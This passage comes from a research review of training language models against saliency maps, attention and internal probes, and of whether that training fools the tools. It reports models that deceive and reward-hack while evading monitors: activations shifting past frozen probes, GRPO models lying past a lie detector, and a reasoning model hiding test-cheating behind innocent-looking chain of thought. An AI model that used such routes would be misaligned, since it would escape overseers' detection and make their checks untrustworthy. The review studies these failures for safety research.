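Training on the gradient maps raised the share of the map inside the garment by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered inputs raised accuracy more, by an average of 4.8 points with the best objective, sufficiency, but improved plausibility only modestly.

The 14-point figure is less of an achievement than it looks. For plain gradients, the share inside the garment is one minus the invariance loss, apart from small differences in computation, so measuring that share after training shows that the optimiser reduced the loss.

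The accuracy gains are probably overstated too. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each objective and report the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images, while the baseline had no strength to tune. Much of the 1.6-point gain could come from that choice, which would make the contrast with the maps greater.

They also computed maps by six methods, only one of which was used in training. The improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are built from input gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the network had simply come to rely on the garment, all six maps should have shifted towards it. A second gradient method is therefore a poor check on a network whose training loss included its input gradients.

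Sufficiency worked best where a program can separate the shortcut from the garment, as with the coloured square and the backgrounds. Gains were weak when the shortcut was a tint on the garment itself, because covering the background doesn't remove it. Accuracy on images with the original shortcut often fell as robustness rose, as one would expect if the network had stopped using a cue that still works on those images.

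### When the map moved further than the network

A map can become less faithful while everything else seems to improve. In one case, ResNet18 was trained with all four objectives combined on images in which the coloured square matched the label 95% of the time. Its accuracy with random squares rose, it did better on the garment alone and worse on the square alone, and its maps shifted strongly towards the garment. But the faithfulness score fell for the explanation methods.

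Dembinsky and colleagues think that the network did come to rely less on the square and more on the garment, but that the maps changed more than the network did. As an invented example, suppose the square accounts for 80% of the network's decision before training and 40% after, while its share of the map falls from 80% to 10%. The network has improved, but the map, which was accurate about the square before, now understates its influence by 30 points. An auditor reading the map would have found the shortcut before training but would probably miss it afterwards, although the network still uses it.

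When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency alone improved accuracy and reliance on the garment but lowered the faithfulness score for all six methods, even though it does not train on the maps. The combined objective includes sufficiency, so the drop in the square example may not come from training on the maps. In some settings, invariance and alignment even raised the faithfulness of gradient maps.

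The deletion test may be part of the problem. It replaces pixels with the average colour, and sufficiency trains the network on images whose background is that same colour, so the network may react differently to deletion however good its map is. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness using only tests that alter the input in ways that occurred in the model's training. By that standard, the test is not quite equivalent for the baseline and the sufficiency network. Adding noise to the pixels instead of replacing them led to similar conclusions, so the replacement colour is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

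Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their images are artificial, that plain gradients were the only training signal, and that nobody tuned the combined objective as a whole. They don't conclude that training on explanations is useless, and they point to work on cracks in materials, where the target map came from the physics of the stress field instead of an outline drawn by a person. They also suggest training networks towards deliberately wrong maps to find out how far a map's appearance can diverge from the network's behaviour.

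For language models, the results apply most directly to losses that differentiate through the signal, such as gradient penalties, RAL and EASE, and less directly to losses that use the signal only as detached token weights.

### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found that good maps can occur without good generalisation, and vice versa. They had expected the two to go together.

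On artificial images with a planted shortcut, networks with better saliency maps did generalise better. The researchers also tested chest X-rays. In one dataset, 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from one imaging centre, and the test data reversed this. In another, the angle of the X-ray was correlated with pneumonia in training, and the correlation was reversed in testing. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), and the overlap between the input gradients and the region marked as relevant (1 is a perfect match).

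| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same activations with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty on the difference between classes | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

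On the pneumonia dataset, the network whose saliency map had the best overlap did no better than chance, and the network that generalised best had a slightly worse map than the ordinary network. The penalty of Ross and colleagues, which had stopped a network from relying on grey patches in digit images, did not help on either dataset.

A likely reason is that shortcuts in real X-rays, such as exposure and contrast, affect the lungs as much as the corners of the image, so a network can rely on the right region and still use the wrong cue. Viviano and colleagues note that their datasets were small and the shifts severe, and some results varied a lot between runs. Their experiment is still good evidence against treating a tidy saliency map as a sign of a sound model.

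### Random targets that work as well as real ones

If a method works because the model learns to use the right evidence, it should fail when the model is trained to use the wrong evidence. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on HINT and SCR, two methods for answering questions about images. Both train the network's gradients to be larger on image regions that human annotations mark as relevant. The most common answers in the test set differ from those in the training set, so a network that only learns which answers are frequent does badly.

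| Regions used as targets | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| From human annotations | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| The reverse of those | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The gain of eight or nine points did not depend on which parts of the image the network used. The versions also overlapped by about 90% or more in which questions they got right and wrong. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to about 75%, and Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss simply weakened the network's bias toward common answers. They got 48.9% test accuracy with a loss that ignores images and lowers the score of every answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training examples.

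The real targets improved the maps. Among correct answers, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones 70% of the time for HINT and 80% for SCR, and more often with the false targets. Someone who saw only the accuracy and the maps would have concluded that better grounding had raised the accuracy.

EASE passes this control. It did worse than its baseline when its boxes were placed randomly, so its targets mattered. But rewarding attention to physics diagrams worked about as well as rewarding attention to random patches.

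### Faithfulness scores can be gamed too

Hsia and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores can also mislead once someone optimises them. They trained a detector to distinguish ordinary film reviews, reviews reduced to their highlighted words, and reviews with those words removed. Ordinary reviews went to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations did not change. When the highlighted words were missing, the program reported almost no confidence in the original prediction.

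Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention maps. Even randomly highlighted words reached 0.65, higher than any real explanation method scored without manipulation.

Nobody would deliberately build such a detector in an ordinary training run, so this shows only what is possible. Unlike saliency guided training, attention-weighted reinforcement learning doesn't feed altered inputs to the model, so perturbation tests are more trustworthy on models trained that way.

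### Ordinary training changes readability as well

If a model's attention map is less faithful after attention-weighted training than before, the weighting may not be the cause, because any training can change how easy a model is to interpret.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this with models they had trained to have a harmless quirk. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers instilled each quirk with seven different training methods, adjusting the training until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tested how well four interpretability tools, none of which had been used in the training, could uncover it.

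The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers. Generating the training data in a different way also changed the scores. Shuffling the data made little difference, though the researchers tested this for only one quirk.

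These models had about a billion parameters, and the tools analyzed activations, not saliency maps. But ordinary training choices also affect saliency maps. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training benefited the maps but also made them less stable relative to the output. The maps could change noticeably even when the prediction stayed the same and the logits hardly changed. Comparing one model before and after training cannot separate such effects from the effect of training on saliency.

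### A before-and-after test for attention weights

A suitable test would train two copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of steps, one with attention weights and one with plain GRPO. A third copy, trained with random weights in place of the attention weights, would show whether uneven updates matter by themselves.

All the models, including the starting one, would then take Dong and colleagues' blocking test, which cuts off attention to either the top-ranked 20% of earlier tokens or a random 20%. The gap between how often the answer changes in the two cases measures how well the score picks out tokens that matter. It was 16.4 points in their experiment. Here is an invented outcome:

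| Model | Answers changed, top tokens blocked | Answers changed, random tokens blocked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 30% | 16 |
| After plain GRPO | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| After GRPO with attention weights | 36% | 29% | 7 |

The gap fell by nine points in the weighted model and by two under plain GRPO, so the weighting accounts for seven. With 500 problems, the sampling error on that seven-point difference is about four points if the trials are independent, so even an effect this large would be doubtful. With 2,000 problems, the error would be about two points. This error doesn't include variation between training runs, so several runs of each kind would still be necessary.

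A smaller gap could mean that the attention map no longer reflects what the model relies on, or that the model no longer depends on any small set of tokens. An attribution method that wasn't used in training can distinguish between these explanations. OAR-P's score would work because it doesn't use attention. If the attention gap shrank but blocking the tokens that OAR-P ranks highest still changed many answers, the first explanation would be correct. If the OAR-P gap also shrank, the model would probably have become more robust.

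For a fair comparison, each method must block the same number of tokens. Otherwise, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out, scores with different averages can remove different amounts of information. The models should also be about equally accurate, for the same reason that Szablewski and colleagues matched their quirks. Saved checkpoints would make it easier to match accuracy.

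*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) already runs perturbation tests on maths problems with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. But Li et al., Dong et al., Jiao et al. and Huang et al. don't report such a comparison for their attention-weighted models. Someone else may have run one, but no such run is known.

In the closest work, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), Zhong, Shao and McKeown trained a small recurrent network to judge how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. They added a loss that pulled its attention towards the words that human annotators had picked. To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the network's confidence most, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching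 it.

On a dataset about who helps or harms whom, the count fell from 8.5 words to 2.0 for correct predictions. Almost all of the improvement needed only 100 annotated examples. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, attention moved from "Medicare" to "hurt". Training on attention made it a better diagnostic, as measured by a test that was not part of the loss.

On a second dataset, of opinions in news articles, people preferred the trained attention maps 34.7% of the time and the untrained ones 18.0%, with the rest tied. But with the trained maps, a reader would have needed to check 17 words to find the most influential one, more than by picking at random. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the annotations in the news data were longer, averaging more than four words compared with fewer than two in the other dataset, and so included words the network did not need.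 They do not report the number of checks for the untrained network on the news data, so its attention may have been just as unfaithful.

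## What happens when models are trained on probes and other internal readings

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a text is harmful, from a model's internal activations. Several teams have trained models using probes instead of saliency signals and compared the models' behavior before and after training. In most cases, they also tested whether probes still worked on the trained models.

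### Three ways for the loss to fall

Suppose a model complies with 70% of harmful requests. A probe scores each answer, with positive scores for harmful text and negative scores for harmless text, and the loss penalises any score above −1. The loss can fall in three ways:

- **Behaviour improves.** The model writes fewer harmful answers, so the probe has less to detect.
- **The representation moves.** The model still writes harmful answers, but its activations shift until the probe scores them as harmless.
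- **The reading loses accuracy.** The model still writes harmful answers, but its activations no longer separate harmful text from harmless text, so a new probe of the same kind fails too.

Three measurements tell these apart. A judge that sees only the text measures behaviour. Running the old probe on a fixed set of harmful texts shows whether the representation has moved. Training a new probe on the changed model's activations shows whether the information is still there. These are invented results:

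| Outcome | Harmful requests answered | Harmful texts the old probe flags | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour improves | 5% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Representation moves | 70% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Reading loses accuracy | 70% | 0% | 0.55 |

The old probe's AUC can stay the same even when training moves the representation, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks harmful texts against harmless ones. If training lowers the scores of harmful texts from 2 to −2 and those of harmless texts from −2 to −6, the old probe no longer flags anything, but its AUC is still 1. Real training runs can also mix the three outcomes.

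### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, reports the fullest set of these measurements. The harmfulness experiments used two models that comply with dangerous requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct, after a program had removed the internal direction behind its refusals. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had not been safety-trained to refuse such requests. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

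The researchers trained the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. A linear probe computes $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$ at each token. A non-linear probe first passes the activation through a layer of ReLU units. They also tried sets of 16 probes, which flag a token if any probe gives a positive score.

At each training step, the model answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful. The program scores every token of the answers and minimises

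$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1+z_k(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens and $K$ is the number of probes. With a single probe, a token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and a token that scores −3 adds nothing. The second term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary instructions. Gradients flow through the probe into the model, and the loss does not specify what a good answer would be.

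In the frozen runs, the probe never changes. In the updated runs, the program passes the same labelled answers through the changed model after every step and trains the probe further on the new activations. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 on 40 requests that the team did not use to choose checkpoints.

| Training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
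| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO with 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but most of the harmful behaviour remained, and average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless texts shifted together towards the probe's harmless side, until those for the harmful texts crossed its threshold. The two groups stayed separate. For the Llama model trained against a frozen linear probe, a new probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training.

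Updating the probe prevents this. In the earlier example, a refitted probe would put its threshold between −2 and −6, and the loss would penalise the harmful texts again. Some updated probes ended up almost at right angles to the original, so more than the threshold had changed. Replacing the probe with a new one after every step worked about as well as updating it.

### What the models wrote instead

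The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers at the selected checkpoints. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, it promised one and then counted from 1 to 61.

Broken text like this made up a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral. Mistral's harmfulness score of 0.01 therefore partly reflects how often it failed to write anything usable. The damage was mostly limited to harmful requests, because the team selected only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance on knowledge, maths and following instructions.

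The new behaviour was also easy to remove. The team trained the models further on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content. The harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama model, with its refusals intact, stayed at about 0.12. Probe training may have added only a small update to a model without refusals, which further training then overrode, but the team did not test this explanation.

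Honesty training produced better answers. The team trained the probes on examples in which a model had followed instructions to deceive, then tested Qwen3-14B on MASK, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its answers to neutral questions. When asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented suppressed records and whistleblowers. After training, it answered that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

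The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear probes. These gains are probably overstated, because the team used the same 100 MASK prompts to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. With 100 prompts, each score has a sampling error of about five points. The 28-point gain with 16 linear probes is too large to come from sampling error alone, but the 16-point gain with one linear probe is less certain.

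### What new probes recover

The team also trained new linear probes on the finished models:

| Training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The AUC fell by at most 0.03. On three other kinds of data, the largest fall was from 0.97 to 0.91. Updated probes therefore improved behaviour without destroying the information a probe needs, at least over 30 to 50 training steps.

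However, in the main test the models read labelled answers from an existing dataset. The test shows that a trained model still distinguishes harmful text when reading it, but a monitor must catch the model while it is writing harmful text of its own, which could involve different activations. In one example from the team, a new probe scored the trained model's own writing and gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe, which suggests that the probe was partly detecting vocabulary.

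### Probes that label pairs and probes that penalise

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using a probe to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to respond to toxic internet comments. For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each comment. They used the probe to select the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to predict toxic comments and added a penalty to the loss based on the frozen probe's toxicity estimate, with gradients flowing through the probe.

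They then tested probes held out of training and new probes trained on the finished model. The original model's responses were toxic 22% to 23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes' AUC | New probes' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks pairs | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks pairs | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick pairs | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
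| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The lowest AUCs came from a model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. But they used the probe only to choose which of the original model's responses counted as better, and DPO's loss doesn't measure the trained model's activations, so any such effect must be indirect. The difference could also be due to chance, because they ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy.

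The penalty had little effect on behaviour, as the fall from 38% to 35% is three responses out of 100. The AUC of the probe used in the penalty fell from 0.974 to 0.942, while new probes did at least as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered the scores of all texts without changing their order much, as in the frozen runs on harmfulness.

Wehner and Fritz had hoped that ten probes would be harder to satisfy than one without a real change in behaviour. The probes did differ, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights. Using ten instead of one raised the held-out AUC after DPO but made no clear difference after fine-tuning. They conclude that an ensemble is mostly unnecessary when one can train a new probe afterwards.

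### Rewards read from a frozen model

A frozen probe can still read the activations of a model that is being trained, as in the harmfulness experiments. If the probe instead reads a separate, frozen model, the model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations alone.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When a monitoring probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the model kept, retracted or corrected it. Other probes read the original model's activations as it processed this reply and estimated whether the reply had fixed the problem. The reward was that estimate multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the reply was readable and on topic.

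The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The unaided model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per response, compared with 63.6), so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

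Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The chosen corrections were about as good as those chosen with the original model's activations. This is evidence that training had not made the probes less reliable, though from only one training run. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both.

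Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a harder case, in which an undetected lie earns more than the truth. Their simulated labellers tend to prefer deceptive answers unless a lie detector flags them. The detector is a linear probe on the activations of a Llama 3.1 8B model. A truthful answer is worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, so a labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

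Cundy and Gleave used the resulting labels to train models with DPO or GRPO. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Some GRPO models deceived more than 85% of the time while escaping the detector, but others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or a stronger penalty kept the model close to its starting point. They attribute the difference between the two methods to exploration, since GRPO lets the model try new responses while DPO learns from a fixed set.

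The detector always read the original model, so these lies did not escape detection by shifting the trained model's activations. The detector missed the text itself. Reading a frozen model therefore prevents evasion through changed activations, but not through changed text. Prasad and colleagues may have avoided this problem partly because their reward gave the model no reason to prefer a false claim.

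### Filtering tokens and shaping rewards

The next experiments come closer to token weighting. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used interpretability tools to control what models learn from preference data. Their main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 response pairs. They first looked for internal features that differ between preferred and rejected responses, such as features for formatting and refusals. These features help predict what a model will learn from the data.

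They then tried to stop unwanted lessons. Token filtering removes the tokens that express a concept from the training loss. Reward shaping subtracts a concept score $s$ from the reward $r$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2 and an emoji score of 1, while the rejected response has a reward of 1 and an emoji score of 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gap between their rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.5, so the model learns less from a preference that is partly due to emoji.

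Preference training made a Llama model use more bold text, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines. Token filtering and reward shaping generally brought these back towards their earlier levels with little loss of accuracy on other tasks, although the results depended on which tool supplied the score. A simple text search counted the formatting without using any internal readings, so the evidence is fairly direct.

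Filtering with a probe for one kind of formatting also reduced other kinds, perhaps because the probe detected formatted text in general. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many narrower features, had fewer side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting.

Preference training had made four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters more willing to answer harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently restored refusals without also making the models refuse harmless requests. Increasing $\lambda$ produced more refusals. Filtering cannot do this because it can only remove what the models would otherwise learn from the data.

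Neither approach reduced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, by much. Reward shaping returned it roughly to the level before preference training, which was already high, and a higher $\lambda$ lowered general accuracy instead of sycophancy. The best methods also reduced four narrower behaviours, but only the drop in invented web links in answers about sensitive subjects was large enough to rule out chance. Bhalla and colleagues think that the data contained too few clear examples of these behaviours and that the concepts overlapped with others.

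Activation steering, which adds a concept's direction to the activations during training, did change a model's internals in an unwanted way. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the preferred responses to strengthen refusals, the refusal direction had less effect on the model after training. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only part of the effect. They suggest that the data was training the model to refuse less, so the model learned to counteract the added direction. Steering the rejected responses instead left a more usable refusal direction.

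Unlike the harmfulness study, these experiments did not train new probes after filtering or reward shaping. They show that the methods can change behaviour, but not whether a new probe could detect the concept as easily as before.

### How far the results carry over to saliency signals

No experiment has compared probe losses and saliency weights on the same model. What follows is inference from how the losses work.

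With a detached token weight, the training target still comes from elsewhere, such as a checked answer or a preference label. If training rearranged a model's attention without changing its outputs, the answers would receive the same rewards as before under attention-weighted GRPO, and the weights would only redistribute the next update among the tokens. The loss therefore does not directly train the model to produce a particular attention map. A frozen probe loss, by contrast, can fall to zero after a similar rearrangement of activations.

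| Training | Can the loss fall because the reading moves? | Closest probe experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Detached token weights | No | Token filtering; pairs chosen by a probe |
| Reward computed from live attention | Only by favouring responses with better readings | None of those above, whose rewards read a frozen model |
| Loss differentiated through gradients or attention | Yes | Frozen and updated probes; the toxicity penalty |

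Token filtering is an extreme form of token weighting in which some tokens get a weight of 0 and the rest get 1. Its success with formatting supports the idea that an internal reading can be used to choose what to train on without becoming a training target itself. Attention weighting is only partly comparable, because the filters screened a fixed dataset for a chosen concept, while live attention weights come from a model that changes as it writes new responses.

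Training can also make a signal stop working without rewarding that signal. In the toxicity experiments, new probes did worst on a model that had learned from a text classifier's choices. If that result is more than noise, detaching a saliency weight removes one cause of damage but does not guarantee that the saliency map stays accurate.

Gradient penalties and losses on attention resemble probe losses more closely, because a training update can lower them by changing the reading itself. Fel and colleagues penalised an internal direction and found that the penalty worked better when they recomputed the direction than when they kept it fixed, much as in the harmfulness study. The two studies used different kinds of model and different penalties, so the failure of fixed targets is probably not specific to one set-up.

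Attention may be harder than a probe score to change without affecting the model's output. A probe sits outside the model, and later layers can adapt to a shift in the activations it reads, whereas changing attention weights usually changes the output too. Input gradients offer less protection because the loss measures them only at the training examples and not between them.

Updating the probe, the remedy that worked for probes, is also hard to apply to attention maps. It requires texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. An attention map has no threshold to refit, and there are usually no labels for which tokens a model relied on. The boxes used in EASE mark the evidence a model should use, which may differ from the evidence it does use. The nearest substitute would be to remove tokens at intervals during training, measure how the answer changes, and use the results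 to reselect the heads and layers to read.

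## Arguments over training on model internals, and the safeguards proposed

The probe experiments are relevant to a wider dispute over whether developers should train on model internals at all. Most of the dispute is about detectors of bad behaviour, such as probes and language models that monitor another model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Saliency signals are rarely discussed, and some of the arguments don't apply well to them.

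### The case against

The central argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

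An invented example shows both effects. A model writes 1,000 solutions to coding problems, of which half are honest and half cheat by copying the expected test results into the code. A probe flags 95% of the cheats and none of the honest solutions, and the training program penalises whatever the probe flags. The 500 honest solutions and 25 undetected cheats go unpenalised, so the first updates mostly favour honesty. But if undetected cheats receive more reward than honest solutions, and each round of training multiplies their ratio to honest solutions by 1.5, they outnumber the honest solutions after eight rounds. If both receive the same reward, the undetected cheats' share stays at about 5%.

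Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on tools that analyse that process. Developers need these tools to detect misbehaviour. If they train on a tool and it then finds no misbehaviour, the model may be behaving well or may have learned to avoid detection.

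The essay responded to an experiment at OpenAI. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought for cheating on coding tasks. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward, a little training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the baseline. With further training, the model kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking reasoning.

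The argument also depends on which tests developers will have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), argues that developers must keep at least one test, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training. Otherwise, he says, they cannot make a good case that the model hasn't learned to fool the test.

### Whether internals need special protection

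Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doesn't know whether training on internals would be good for frontier models, and wants researchers to find out. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that some goals may be easier to specify from internals than from answers, such as goals that depend on whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and developers accept this for behaviour, so Nanda sees no reason in principle to forbid it for internals.

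Bronson Schoen objected in a comment that training on internals differs from training on behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have hidden it from the last check they had. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes might still work, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

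Schoen and Nanda disagree about whether training on one tool for inspecting a model's internals spoils the others, and about the burden of proof. Schoen expects developers to adopt any technique that improves performance unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda thinks that showing this would be easy, but that critics would also have to show that the damaged tool was useful.

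In February 2026, Nanda didn't trust any existing lie detector and considered the use of interpretability in audits experimental. Ten months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models did. This greater need strengthens the case for protecting internal checks, but it doesn't make the tools more reliable.

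### When the loop does not close

Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's premise for language models but denies that it holds for every possible system. His counterexample is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must be responding to something inside the brain's model of the world. Yet people don't generally learn to stop noticing that their friends are suffering.

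Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward system reads beliefs, but the reward changes desires, so no update directly trains the beliefs to mislead the system that reads them. Language models have no such division, and he thinks straightforward training of this kind on them is almost certainly a very bad idea. He makes an exception for tools good enough to detect any bad thought, but considers such tools unlikely.

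Byrnes later added in a correction that the separation prevents training from directly creating a deceptive plan that evades the detector, but not from reinforcing one that already exists. Suppose the beliefs already include two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. If the system happens to try the other, it earns a reward and becomes more likely to try it again. Reading rewards from a frozen model has a similar limit, since Cundy and Gleave's models could still learn to write lies that the detector missed.

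A reader suggested gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, so that rewards based on the model's internals would change only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that nobody knows whether language models have such parameters or whether researchers could create them without hurting performance.

### Steering what a model learns

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, wants to use them to choose what a model learns from its data. The company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Thomas McGrath, gives the example of a model training on maths solutions written in pirate speech. Ordinary training teaches the model both the maths and the pirate speech.

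To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. If feature $k$ has direction $f_k$ and strength $a_{t,k}$ at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activations there, its share of the update over $T$ tokens is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,k}\,\langle f_k, g_t\rangle$$

This attribution score is much like the gradient-times-input score in OAR-G, but it applies to internal features instead of tokens. A person or another model could then read the features' labels and decide to keep the maths and drop the pirate speech.

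Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because training on the data still favors pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is not to fight gradient descent. Nanda makes the related point that an intervention has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if there is another good way to fit the data, the intervention only has to make that way slightly easier.

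Critics responded in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a discussion Satya Benson began by asking whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One reader argued that choosing between components would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. Another compared the proposal to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

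Critics and Goodfire disagree about whether optimisation will always find a way around the tool. Goodfire treats this as an empirical question, and its best evidence is that reward probes still worked after the hallucination training by Prasad and colleagues. That result counts against the critics' general claim, but it is weak evidence about tasks where undetected deception is rewarded.

### How easily a model can evade the tool

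A third position is that Yudkowsky's claim is correct but the balance between its two effects varies widely. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer williawa, argues that if a probe is accurate, nearly all the responses that escape its penalty are honest, so reinforcement learning mostly reinforces honesty, as in the first round of the coding example.

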